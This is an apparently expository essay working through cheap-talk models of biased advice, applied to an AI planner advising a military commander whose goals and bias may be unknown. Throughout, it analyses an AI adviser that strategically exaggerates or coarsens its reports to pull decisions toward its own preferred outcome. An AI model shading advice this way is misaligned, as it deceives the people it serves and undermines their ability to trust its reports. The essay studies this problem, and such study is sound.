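# Models of biased expert advice and their limits for AI advisers with unknown objectives

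## What do the standard models of biased advice assume, and what do they conclude?

Models of biased advice are a part of game theory. In these models, an expert knows the facts, a decision maker has to act on them, and the two want somewhat different things. For example, a broker recommends a fund to an investor, or a think tank briefs a lawmaker. The expert has a stake in the decision, and the decision maker knows it. The expert chooses words based on how the decision maker will interpret them, and the decision maker considers why someone with that stake would choose those words.

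An expert who wants exactly what the listener wants can tell the truth, but the listener has no reason to believe an expert whose interests are directly opposed. Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) traces the standard model to curiosity about the cases between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyzes those cases, and most later work starts from its game, known as the Crawford–Sobel model.

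Economists developed the theory of biased advice with human experts in mind. An AI adviser may have goals that nobody knows or that are quite unlike a person's. It may also know vastly more than the person it advises, or be able to predict how that person will reason. To find out how much of the theory still holds in these cases, we have to go through the derivation and see which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

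### The commander and the planner

A military commander must decide what share of a reserve to commit. The right share, called the state and written ω, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on enemy strength, roads, weather and much else. An AI planner has processed all of this and knows ω. The commander does not know ω and, before hearing any advice, regards every value as equally likely (a uniform distribution). The planner (the adviser, or sender) sends the commander (the receiver) a message, and the commander then commits a share, a.

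The commander's loss is (a − ω)², so an error of 20 percentage points costs four times as much as an error of 10. The planner's loss is (a − ω − b)². The number b is the bias: whatever the right share is, the planner's favourite share lies b above it. With b = 0.04 the planner always wants four percentage points more of the reserve in the battle than is good for the commander. ("Wants" is shorthand here. It means only that the planner's choice of message minimises that loss.)

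The message is cheap talk. Sending it does not directly affect the adviser's payoff, it binds nobody, and the commander cannot check it. This distinguishes the game from some related models that Wolitzky lists. In models of persuasion, the adviser commits to a disclosure policy before seeing the facts, and in models of hard evidence, the facts limit which messages the adviser can send. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that cheap talk often describes ordinary advice more naturally, because advisers can seldom commit to a policy in a way that others can trust.

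A solution of the game is an equilibrium, which must meet three conditions. In every state, the planner sends a message that serves it best, given how the commander responds to each message. After every message, the commander takes the action that serves her best, given what she then believes. She forms those beliefs by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to the way the planner actually chooses its messages.

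### Why the planner cannot just report the number

If the commander took reports at face value, a planner that saw ω = 0.40 would report 0.44 and get what it wanted. But the commander knows about the bias, so she would subtract 0.04. The planner would then do better to report 0.48, and the adjustments would continue without end. More formally, if each state had its own message and the commander decoded every message correctly, a planner that saw 0.40 would gain by sending the message for 0.44. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium for any bias above zero.

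Full truth-telling fails because the adviser can tell small lies. Wolitzky works through an example with four possible states, a quarter apart, and a bias of 3/16. An adviser who sees the lowest state can report the next one up, which puts the action 1/16 from the adviser's ideal instead of 3/16, so truth-telling fails. If the four states are equally likely and the bias is below 1/8, the adviser has no reason to lie, because even the smallest lie would move the action further from the adviser's ideal. When the state is continuous, the adviser can always exaggerate slightly, so communication works only if it is coarse enough to rule out small lies.

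How coarse? Take two shares, a and a larger one a′, that the commander commits after two different messages. At some state t the planner is indifferent between them, which means that its ideal share, t + b, lies exactly halfway between a and a′. Below t it prefers a, and above t it prefers a′. A commander who hears the message that leads to a can therefore infer that the state is at most t, and she will commit no more than t. So a is at most (a + a′)/2 − b, which rearranges to

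a′ − a ≥ 2b.

Different messages must lead to actions at least 2b apart. With b = 0.04, at most thirteen different actions fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky proves the general version of this argument, which also implies that the states leading to any one action form an unbroken interval. Every equilibrium therefore divides the range into intervals, and the planner reveals only which interval contains the state. Sobel and Crawford call this a partition.

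### How long the intervals are

The only remaining step is to find the interval boundaries. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full algebra because it uses the game to test language models. When the models play the adviser, they mostly announce the state plus their bias instead of an interval.

Let two neighbouring intervals run from s to t and from t to u. A commander who learns only that the state lies between s and t commits the average of the possible states, which under a uniform distribution is the midpoint, (s + t)/2. For the upper interval she commits (t + u)/2. A planner that observes exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred one of them, so would its neighbours just across the boundary, and the boundary would lie somewhere else. Indifference means that its ideal share is halfway between the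 two actions:

t + b = ½ · [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2].

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − s) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ and there are N of them, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The lowest interval must have positive length, so N intervals can exist only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals are possible only if the bias b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the same cut-offs as 1/(2N(N + 1)), the bias at which the maximum number of intervals drops from N + 1 to N.

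The intervals grow longer because an upward-biased planner would otherwise be tempted to send the next message up. To remove that temptation, the next message must lead to a share too large even for the planner, which requires a long upper interval. High recommendations are therefore less precise than low ones, and a planner known to favour large commitments can be believed when it recommends a small one.

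### The case b = 0.04 in full

With a bias of b = 0.04, 2bN(N − 1) is 0.96 for N = 4 and 1.6 for N = 5. Because this value must be below 1, there can be at most four intervals. When there are four, the lowest has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01.

| Right share lies between | Length | Commander commits | Contribution to her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.01 and 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.0004 |
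| 0.18 and 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 | 0.0030 |
| 0.51 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 | 0.0098 |

The last column uses the fact that a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length ℓ has variance ℓ²/12. The state falls in the interval with probability ℓ, so the interval contributes ℓ³/12 to the expected loss. The total is about 0.0132. With no advice, the commander would commit half the reserve every time, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833. Advice therefore reduces her typical error (the square root of the loss) from about 29 percentage points to about 11.

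At the boundary of 0.51, the planner would like to see 0.55 committed. The messages on either side lead to commitments of 0.345 and 0.755, each 0.205 away from 0.55, so the planner is indifferent between them. When the right share is 0.50, the commander commits 34.5% of her reserve, and when it is 0.52, she commits 75.5%. Both the planner and the commander would prefer something near 50% in both cases, but they cannot get there by talk.

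Three quarters of the loss comes from the top interval. With four equal intervals, the loss would be only 0.0052, so most of the actual loss comes from the unequal lengths. The tiny lowest interval hardly reduces the loss, since the best three-interval partition has a loss of 0.0135, almost the same as the four-interval one.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tabulate the same quantities for several biases:

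| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Commander's loss | Planner's loss | Planner's loss if the truth were believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

For small biases, the commander's loss is close to b/3, so it shrinks slowly, in proportion to the bias. A planner whose favourite share is one percentage point too high can still convey only seven intervals.

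### Babbling, and which equilibrium to expect

Every level of bias allows an equilibrium that economists call babbling, in which the planner picks its messages without regard to the state and the commander ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the messages contain no information for the commander to use, and the planner has no reason to make them informative if they will be ignored. The commander's loss is 0.0833, the same as with no advice. Once the bias reaches 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium in the commander's game. It is also the only outcome, whatever the parameter values, when the two parties' interests are exactly opposed or when the adviser wants the same extreme action in every state, such as a planner that always wants the whole reserve sent in.

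Below that level several equilibria coexist. With b = 0.04 there are equilibria with four, three and two intervals, as well as a babbling equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's first theorem includes the result that a coarser equilibrium always exists alongside a finer one. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, so the theorem still holds.

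Economists usually assume that the parties settle on the finest partition, partly because both prefer it. The commander commits the average of the possible states after each message, so her errors cancel out on average and the planner's expected loss is hers plus b². Anything that reduces her loss therefore reduces the planner's by the same amount. Wolitzky also describes a more formal argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which is that only under the finest partition would a planner that observed the lowest state not want to prove it, if it could. When the state is 0, the planner wants 0.04. In the three-interval equilibrium, the message for the lowest interval leads to about 0.087, while proof that the state is 0 would lead to 0, which is nearer to 0.04, so the planner would want to prove it. In the four-interval equilibrium, the lowest message leads to 0.005, which is nearer to 0.04 than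 0 is, so the planner would rather send the message.

These arguments make the finest partition a reasonable guess, but they don't guarantee it. A commander and a planner can also be in a babbling equilibrium, where the planner's advice carries no information and the commander ignores it, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

### Who pays for the mistrust

Because the commander corrects fully for the planner's bias, the average share committed in the four-interval equilibrium is exactly 0.5, the same as the average right share. The coarse messages therefore get the planner none of its extra four points. Its loss is 0.0148, of which 0.0016 (b²) comes from the bias and the rest from the commander's imprecision. If the planner could bind itself to report the truth, and the commander believed it, its loss would fall to 0.0016, about a ninth as much, and the commander's would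 fall to zero.

The planner would sign such a contract before seeing the state but break it afterwards. If it observes 0.40, it gains by reporting 0.44 to a commander who believes it. Babichenko and colleagues note that an adviser without commitment must, in each state, send only messages that are optimal in that state, and a promise does not change which messages are optimal. The commander also has a commitment problem. She would lose only about 0.0016 if she could bind herself to follow every recommendation exactly, but once she receives a precise report, she will want to correct it.

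Richer forms of talk recover a little of this. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura 2007) shows that, for almost every level of bias, both parties can be better off if the channel sometimes replaces the message with a random one. Krishna and Morgan get a similar effect from several rounds of conversation with a lottery in between. In Wolitzky's worked example of their idea, the bias is 0.1 and the best single message reveals only whether the state is above 0.3. In the longer conversation, the adviser first reveals whether the state is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery with a 5/9 chance of success decides whether the adviser may also reveal whether it is above 0.4. The risk that the lottery fails and leaves the message vague makes the adviser more candid in the first round. The commander's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, so a single message is not the best that talk can achieve, though it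 comes close in this example.

### Where the assumptions enter

Three assumptions did the work in this derivation, and each can fail when the adviser is an AI system.

A common prior means that both parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed since. The commander's midpoint responses depend on that prior. Suppose she thought large shares likelier than small ones, with a probability that rises in proportion to ω. She would then answer the top message with 0.78 instead of 0.755, and the one below it with 0.37 instead of 0.345. A planner that observed 0.51 would no longer be indifferent between the two messages, so the boundaries would have to move. The planner can work out the new boundaries only if it knows her prior. The expected loss of 0.0132 also depends on the common prior, because it is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives both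 parties. Blume and colleagues' restatement explicitly makes the distribution of the state common knowledge, a strong assumption which means that both parties know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

The "+ b" in the indifference condition is a known scalar bias, which involves two assumptions. The first is that the adviser's goal is the receiver's goal shifted by a single number. Crawford and Sobel need a somewhat weaker condition, that the adviser's ideal action rises with the state and stays above the receiver's by at least some minimum gap. The second assumption is that the receiver knows the gap. Without knowing b, the commander cannot tell that the third message covers 0.18 to 0.51. Suppose she uses the responses worked out for a bias of 0.04, and the planner knows this, but its real bias is 0.4. The planner then sends the top message whenever the right share is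 above 0.15 and the one below it otherwise. Her loss is about 0.090, worse than if she had ignored the planner. A smaller mistake can even help her. If the real bias is 0.12, her loss from the same responses is 0.022, less than the 0.035 she would lose in equilibrium with the bias known, because her misplaced trust acts as a commitment not to over-correct.

The standard models assume a Bayesian receiver, who updates her beliefs correctly given the adviser's actual strategy. The earlier step in which each message led to the average state in its interval relied on both this assumption and the prior. Babichenko and colleagues state explicitly that the receiver must know the adviser's signalling policy, meaning the probability of each message in each state, and apply Bayes' rule to it. In practice, a commander would need long experience with the planner, or the ability to work out its strategy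 from its incentives. The planner must also know that she reasons this way, because it chooses messages by predicting her responses.

### The conclusions to test

Economists draw a handful of lessons from this model and its close relatives. Some are theorems and others are closer to rules of thumb.

1. Some information always passes when the bias is small. In the commander's game, small means below 1/4.

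2. Less passes as the bias grows. Sobel and Crawford prove that the receiver's expected utility rises as the two parties' preferences become more similar, provided that they coordinate on the finest partition.

3. The receiver is never worse off for listening. This follows from Bayesian updating alone: averaged over the messages she might hear, the uncertainty that remains cannot exceed the uncertainty she started with, and she is free to ignore a message that tells her nothing.

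4. A small bias justifies delegation, meaning that the receiver lets the adviser choose the action. A commander who hands the decision to the planner loses b², or 0.0016 at a bias of 0.04, against 0.0132 when she asks for advice and decides for herself.

5. More expertise is better. This is less a theorem than a habit of reading the model, which compares an adviser who knows the state perfectly with having no adviser at all, and leaves the bias unchanged while doing so.

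6. Several biased advisers can restore the truth. If two planners both observe the state, the commander can threaten to answer conflicting reports with a share that both would hate, and honest reporting becomes an equilibrium when the range of states is large compared with the biases. Battaglini found that such threats are fragile when the decision is a single number and the biases are large: allow a tiny chance that a planner has misread the state, and full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. With two or more quantities to decide, say how much to commit and when, he showed that each planner can report truthfully on the combination of the two about which it has no bias, and the commander can put the reports together. Ambrus and Takahashi found that this can fail in turn when only some combinations are possible.

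## What changes when the bias is unknown but its distribution is known?

So far the commander has known the planner's bias exactly. Suppose now that only the planner knows it, but both know how likely each possible bias is, for example that there is a 90% chance the planner has none. This changes the model only mildly, because the commander can still apply Bayes' rule, with one more unknown to average over. Stock analysts are an example, since an investor can rarely tell whether an analyst's employer profits from a favourable rating.

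### An adviser that may or may not be aligned

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, consider an analyst whose incentives may or may not match the investor's. They prove that any doubt about whether the incentives match, however small, rules out full revelation.

The commander's case shows why. Let the planner be aligned with probability α = 0.9 and otherwise have a bias of b = 0.04. Suppose that an aligned planner could always get exactly the right share committed. Every share between 0 and 1 would then have a message that produces it, and a biased planner that saw 0.40 would send the message for 0.44. On hearing that message, the commander would put probability 0.9 on a right share of 0.44 and 0.1 on 0.40, so she would commit 0.436. An aligned planner that saw 0.44 would therefore not get 0.44, which contradicts the assumption. The shortfall is (1 − α)b,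 which is positive whenever α is below 1. This gives the aligned planner a reason to exaggerate too, and the commander will also discount for that.

Coarse categories still work despite this problem. An aligned planner switches from one message to the next when the right share reaches the midpoint between the two resulting commitments, and a biased planner switches 0.04 earlier. Away from the ends of the range, both therefore use each message over intervals of the same length, so hearing it doesn't change the odds that the planner is aligned. The commander commits the midpoint of the aligned planner's interval, less the average bias, (1 − α)b. The algebra is the same as for a known bias, with the average bias in its place, so each gap between neighbouring commitments is 4(1 − α)b larger than the gap below it. Morgan and Stocken point out that brokerages' rating categories look like this kind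 of equilibrium.

The argument against full revelation fails for very low states. Even when the right share is 0, a biased planner wants b, so it has no use for messages that lead to commitments much smaller than b. Only an aligned planner would send them, so the commander can take them literally. This is why Morgan and Stocken's aligned analyst can sometimes convey bad news credibly but never good news, which a biased analyst would also send. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, notes that the credible range extends no further than the lowest possible state plus the bias, so it is very small when the bias is 0.04.

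A more extreme possible bias makes more of the aligned planner's advice credible. Let the bias, if there is one, be 1, so that a biased planner always wants the largest commitment it can get. In the most informative equilibrium the commander follows every recommendation up to some cap c and answers anything higher with c. The cap has to equal the average right share given a top recommendation, which comes either from an aligned planner that saw more than c or from a biased planner that saw anything at all. These two possibilities balance when

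α(1 − c)²/2 = (1 − α)(c − ½), which gives c = 1/(1 + √(1 − α)).

With α = 0.9, the commander is 90% sure that her planner is aligned, but she will never commit more than 76% of the reserve on its recommendation, because nearly a third of top recommendations come from the biased type. At α = 0.99, this cap rises only to 91%. Her expected loss at α = 0.9 is 0.0192. If she knew the planner's type, she would lose nothing when it was aligned and 0.0833 when it was not, or 0.0083 on average. In this example, knowing the bias would cut her expected loss by more than half.

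Real investors react in roughly this lopsided way. Blanes i Vidal finds that a forecast 10 cents above the consensus raises the share price by 0.15% on average that day, while one 10 cents below lowers it by 0.7%. Investors have reason to react this way, since earnings turn out only 2 cents above the consensus after the optimistic forecasts but 13 cents below it after the pessimistic ones. When an analyst with a record of over-optimism issues the same 10-cent good news, the price does not rise. In Blanes i Vidal's model, unlike Morgan and Stocken's, the honest analyst always reports truthfully rather than strategically, and earnings have no lowest possible value. Without that limit, Morgan and Stocken's credible range disappears, and the investor's reaction instead weakens gradually as the news gets better. The evidence therefore supports the general idea of discounting good news more than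 it supports Morgan and Stocken's particular equilibrium.

### When hiding the bias helps both sides

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, showed that a receiver can do better without knowing the adviser's bias. In their setting, the receiver does not know which way the adviser leans. According to the summary in Li and Liu (2022), *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, with a uniform state and squared losses, both parties do strictly better without disclosure, provided that the bias is not too large.

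For example, suppose the planner's bias is +0.04 or −0.04 with equal odds. If the commander knows the direction, they play the four-interval equilibrium or its mirror image, and she loses 0.0132 either way. If she doesn't know the direction, a message that leads her to commit 0.44 could come from an upward-biased planner who saw 0.40 or a downward-biased one who saw 0.48. The two are equally likely, so the right share averages 0.44, and she should commit that amount. Because she has no reason to discount the message, the planner has no reason to exaggerate in anticipation of a discount. This prevents the cycle of discounting and exaggeration that ruled out precise reports.

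Only the ends of the range need separate treatment. A downward-biased planner that sees any state below 0.08 sends the message for 0.04, the average of those states. Likewise, an upward-biased planner that sees any state above 0.92 sends the message for 0.96. The commander's error is 0.04 in most states and slightly smaller on average near the two ends. Her expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

| What the commander knows, and how finely the planner reports | Commander's loss | Planner's loss |
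|---|---|---|
| Direction known, four messages (the most possible) | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| Direction hidden, two messages | 0.0216 | 0.0216 |
| Direction hidden, four messages | 0.0064 | 0.0056 |
| Direction hidden, unlimited messages | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |

With the same four messages, hiding the direction of the bias halves the commander's loss, because the intervals no longer have to grow in one direction. With unlimited messages, the loss falls by almost nine tenths. But coarse equilibria, such as the one in the two-message row, still exist when the direction is hidden, as does babbling. A commander stuck in one of these equilibria would be better off with disclosure and four messages.

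The odds do not have to be exactly even for her to benefit from not knowing the direction of the bias. If the bias has a 60% chance of being upward, the average bias is 0.008, the number of messages falls from unlimited to eight, and her loss rises to about 0.004. That is still less than a third of her loss when she knows the direction.

How much hiding the bias helps depends on which biases are possible. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) gives an example in which both possible biases lean the same way, with a 40% chance of a bias of 1/6 and a 60% chance of 1/5. The receiver's loss is nearly the same whether the bias is hidden (0.0556) or disclosed (0.0559). In the earlier example, where the planner was either aligned or extreme, disclosure more than halved the loss, because most of the time it showed the commander that the planner could be believed completely.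 In the ±0.04 case, disclosure replaces an average bias of zero with a known bias of 0.04 in one direction or the other, so it never reveals an adviser who can be believed completely.

Li and Liu find a different reason why disclosing an adviser's bias can backfire. In their model, the adviser can stay silent but cannot lie, and sometimes has nothing to report. Suppose the planner's bias is ±0.2 with equal odds and the planner knows the right share only half the time. A commander who does not know the direction of the bias treats silence as neutral and commits 0.5. If she knows that the bias is upward, she suspects that a silent planner is concealing a low number and commits 0.42, which is a mistake whenever the planner had nothing to report. Her loss is 0.0523 without disclosure and 0.0555 with it. If the planner always knows the right share, disclosure helps her.

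### Could the commander simply ask?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a lone adviser that can announce its bias before seeing the state will not do so truthfully in any equilibrium where its later advice is informative. In the ±0.04 example, suppose the commander believed whatever the planner told her about the direction of its bias. An upward-biased planner that admitted its bias would lose 0.0148. If it claimed to be biased downward, she would correct its advice upward, and its loss would fall to 0.0100.

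Their general proof compares two types with biases b₁ and b₂. Suppose that admitting to them leads to equilibria with n and m messages. Honesty requires each type to do at least as well by admitting its own bias as by claiming the other's. Adding these two conditions together gives

(b₁ − b₂)²(2 − 1/n − 1/m) ≤ 0,

which is false unless the biases are equal or both equilibria are babbling. So the commander cannot get around the problem by promising a more detailed conversation to a planner that confesses. Information about the bias has to come from somewhere else, or from competition between advisers, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues show can sometimes draw it out.

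The result is different again if the planner does not know its own bias. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a regional manager whose preference for expansion depends on future demand, which nobody has observed yet. The manager can act only on the expected conflict with headquarters, so the two communicate exactly as they would with a known bias of that size. A planner that knew only that its bias was ±0.04 with equal odds would therefore report the truth, since its expected bias is zero. This model might fit an AI system whose goals become apparent only in situations it has not yet met, but it requires the system to know the odds.

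Jain and Roy also show that headquarters can do better with partial disclosure than with full disclosure or none. It can commission a public study of demand and decide in advance how much detail to publish. In their main example, full disclosure would let the manager draw five distinctions after weak-demand news and none after strong-demand news. The best study is vaguer and allows four distinctions after one report and two after the other. Studies of this kind can reduce headquarters' loss by up to about 10%. These results assume that the parties settle on the finest equilibrium after each report, and Jain and Roy acknowledge that nothing rules out babbling.

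### Many possible biases, and biases that vary with the state

The averaging argument also works with more than two types. Dimitrakas and Sarafidis consider a continuum of possible biases, and the algebra for the middle of the range carries over. As long as every type uses a message over an interval of the same length, the commander subtracts the average bias from the midpoint, and neighbouring gaps grow by four times that average. The spread of the biases still matters because it adds to her error and changes the intervals at the two ends. Having many possible biases is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as both sides know the probabilities.

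A fully known bias can also vary with the state. For example, a planner that overreacts might want 0.72 when the right share is 0.70 and 0.28 when it is 0.30. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, calls such a bias outward, because the adviser's ideal is more extreme than the receiver's at both ends of the range. He restates his earlier result that an outward bias allows equilibria with any number of messages. If the bias always points the same way, there is a limit to how many messages an equilibrium can have.

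The difference follows from the earlier indifference condition, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias at their shared boundary. The overreacting planner's bias is zero at 0.5, negative below it and positive above it, so the intervals can be arbitrarily short around 0.5 and grow towards both ends. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026) applies the same distinction to electricity pricing, with a bias that rises linearly with the state. The number of messages is unlimited if the bias crosses zero within the range of possible states, and limited otherwise. Two planners whose biases are about equally large on average can therefore differ greatly in how much they can convey, and the commander has to know how each bias varies with the state to tell them apart.

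### Which of the standard conclusions still hold

Each type of adviser still partitions the range into unbroken intervals, but the intervals of different types overlap. So when the commander hears a message, she can no longer be sure that the right share lies between two fixed numbers.

An adviser with an unknown bias can still convey some information, sometimes even when a known bias of the same size would prevent it. With a known bias of 0.3, only babbling is possible, and the commander loses 0.0833. If the bias is equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.3 and she does not know which, her loss can be as low as 0.054. The advantage of hiding the bias's direction shrinks as the bias grows and disappears at 0.5. Listening still does not hurt the commander on average if she has the odds right.

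Disclosing the adviser's bias can raise or lower the commander's loss, depending on which biases are possible and how likely each one is. A rule that requires advisers to declare their interests can therefore leave the people they advise worse off, even when everyone complies and reasons correctly.

### Where would the odds on an AI planner's goals come from?

All of these results assume that the odds of an adviser being biased are known. This is a reasonable simplification for stock analysts. There are many analysts, they differ, and their past forecasts and their employers' business ties are on record, so an investor can estimate how often a given kind of analyst is biased. Blanes i Vidal's test uses past forecasts in this way.

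A commander has no comparable population of planners. A thousand copies of one AI model share the same training and presumably the same goals, so consulting all of them gives her only one draw from the distribution. Models from different developers would be separate draws, but there are few of them, they share much of their training data, and the next release may differ from the last. Counting how many past models were aligned would also require a way to determine each one's goals, which is the original problem. Tests and track records might help with that.

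If she falls back on treating every possibility as equally likely, the answer depends on which possibilities she lists. If she lists "upward by 0.04" and "downward by 0.04", she should take recommendations almost literally, but if she lists "aligned" and "upward by 1", she should never commit more than 59% of the reserve. The theory gives the consequences of either list but no reason to prefer one to the other.

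A commander who misjudges the distribution can do worse than if she had ignored the planner. Suppose she puts the probability of alignment, α, at 0.99 and applies the matching cap of 0.91, but planners of this kind are aligned only half the time and otherwise have a bias of 1. Her expected loss is 0.125, compared with 0.083 if she had ignored the planner. Misjudging the size of the bias can do similar damage. A commander who takes reports at face value because she believes the bias is ±0.04 loses only 0.0015 even if every planner leans upward by that amount. If the real bias is +0.4, she loses 0.111. For a receiver who intends to defer, a reliable upper limit on the size of the bias may be more useful than precise odds on its direction.

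The receiver's list of possible sender types also has to be complete. *Robust Communication* (2025) studies senders whose preferences over actions are statistically independent of the receiver's. Such a sender can persuade the receiver if the receiver knows the sender's preferences exactly, but not if those preferences are even slightly private. A commander who considers only shifted versions of her own goal assigns zero probability to planners with independent preferences, and under Bayes' rule no recommendation can raise that probability.

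The theory needs the odds of bias to be common knowledge, so a commander's private estimate would not be enough, even if it were well founded. An investor and an analyst can both look up the same industry statistics. The commander and an AI planner would need an equally public source for the chance that the planner is misaligned, and they might well disagree about that chance.

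## What if adviser and receiver do not share a prior?

In the standard models, the commander and the planner can disagree about a probability only because they have seen different evidence. If they start from different priors, they can also disagree about the battlefield (how likely each share was to be the right one before any reports came in) or about the planner's bias. Disagreement about the battlefield acts like a bias that shrinks as the planner's evidence improves. Disagreement about the bias can in theory do far more damage, even when both know that the bias is tiny.

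### What a common prior buys

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have different evidence.

In the proof, let C be everything that is common knowledge between the commander and the planner, including the planner's probability q that the enemy will attack. The planner might hold any of several pieces of evidence consistent with C, and its probability must be q under each of them, or q would not be common knowledge. Its prior probability of an attack given C is an average of these probabilities, so it is also q. By the same reasoning, the commander's probability equals the commander's prior probability of an attack given C. The two probabilities must therefore match if the commander and the planner share a prior, but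 can differ if they don't.

In Aumann's illustration, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely. One sees a toss land heads and the other sees a different toss land tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If they know that each saw one toss, they both move to 1/2 after exchanging these numbers. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they may need several rounds, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising until they agree.

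Aumann adds that announcing the numbers makes them common knowledge only if the parties trust each other. A planner with a bias of 0.04 has a reason to misstate its estimate, so the theorem cannot solve the commander's problem when their goals conflict. But if they still disagree after a full exchange of views, the theorem implies that their priors differ, somebody is not being candid, or somebody is making mistakes.

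The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person. Bayes' rule governs how beliefs change with evidence but doesn't determine the prior. Morris also argues that if common priors rule out public disagreement, as Aumann's theorem implies, then the assumption misses something important, because apparently rational people disagree in public all the time.

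Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, weakens this second argument by constructing cases in which people share a prior but lack common knowledge of which prior they share. They can then disagree openly while each updates correctly, so public disagreement doesn't prove that priors differ. Hanson (2006) objects on different grounds, arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose the commander thinks that she would have started from different probabilities if she had attended another academy, and that the choice of academy had nothing to do with the enemy's strength. She will then struggle to defend the probabilities she has. This argument is weaker when applied to a commander and an AI planner, because her prior came from a career and the planner's came from training data, and they could easily dispute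 which is the better guide to war.

### A difference of opinion shrinks with evidence

The commander and the planner now have different priors about the right share, ω. Both priors are normal (bell-shaped), ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the commander's mean is 0.5 and the planner's is 0.6. Both still want the right share. The planner no longer knows ω exactly but sees a reading s, which equals ω plus a normal error.

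Anyone who sees s should estimate the right share as

w·s + (1 − w)·(prior mean),

where w, the weight on the evidence, is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, w is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. After a reading of 0.40 the planner wants to commit 0.44, while the commander, if she saw the same reading, would commit 0.42. For any reading, the gap is (1 − w) times the difference between the prior means. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, derive this formula and show that a difference in goals, b, simply adds to it:

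gap = (1 − w)·(difference in prior means) + b.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on evidence, w | Gap from priors 0.10 apart | Gap from goals 0.04 apart | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

For a given reading, the planner has the same reason to shade its report whether the gap comes from its opinion or from its goal. But better evidence removes only the part that comes from opinion. If the planner knows the right share exactly, as in the original example, its own prior no longer matters and it has no conflict with the commander over the battlefield. The commander's prior still matters if their goals differ, because it determines how she answers a vague message.

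This result depends on both parties reading the evidence the same way. Suppose they share a prior mean of 0.5, but the planner gives its evidence a weight of 0.8 and the commander, who trusts the sensors less, would give it 0.5. The planner's preferred action is then higher than hers after a high reading and lower after a low one. This is the outward bias Gordon describes, which puts no limit on the number of possible messages, so this kind of disagreement may hurt communication less than a constant gap would.

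People who disagree about what evidence means can also keep disagreeing however much of it they see. If the planner is certain that the sensors read 0.05 too low, and the commander is certain that they are accurate, even perfect data leave their estimates 0.05 apart. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) questions the common argument that shared experience eliminates differences in priors. A companion paper by the same authors, *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, shows that people who are sufficiently unsure how to interpret signals can still disagree after seeing infinitely many of them, and can even be certain in advance that they will.

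The commander may not be able to tell an odd opinion from an odd goal. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) proves for its model that an observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot work out both its beliefs and its preferences. Based on the table, the commander could check whether the gap narrows when the evidence improves, but a gap that persists could still come from either a different goal or a different view of the sensors.

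### Can disagreement improve advice?

Che and Kartik find that a difference of opinion can give an adviser more reason to look for evidence. Their adviser must work to obtain evidence, may fail, and can hide what it finds but not falsify it. Suppose first that the evidence is public. If the planner shares the commander's prior, a reading with an error of 0.1 cuts the planner's expected loss by 0.032 by reducing uncertainty. If the planner's prior mean is 0.10 higher, it gains a further 0.0096, because it expects the evidence to move her closer to its view. Without evidence she would commit 0.10 less than the planner thinks right, and with evidence it expects her to commit only 0.02 less. The planner therefore has about 30% more reason to look for evidence. A planner whose goal differs by 0.10 doesn't have this extra motive, because the gap stays at 0.10 whatever the evidence shows.

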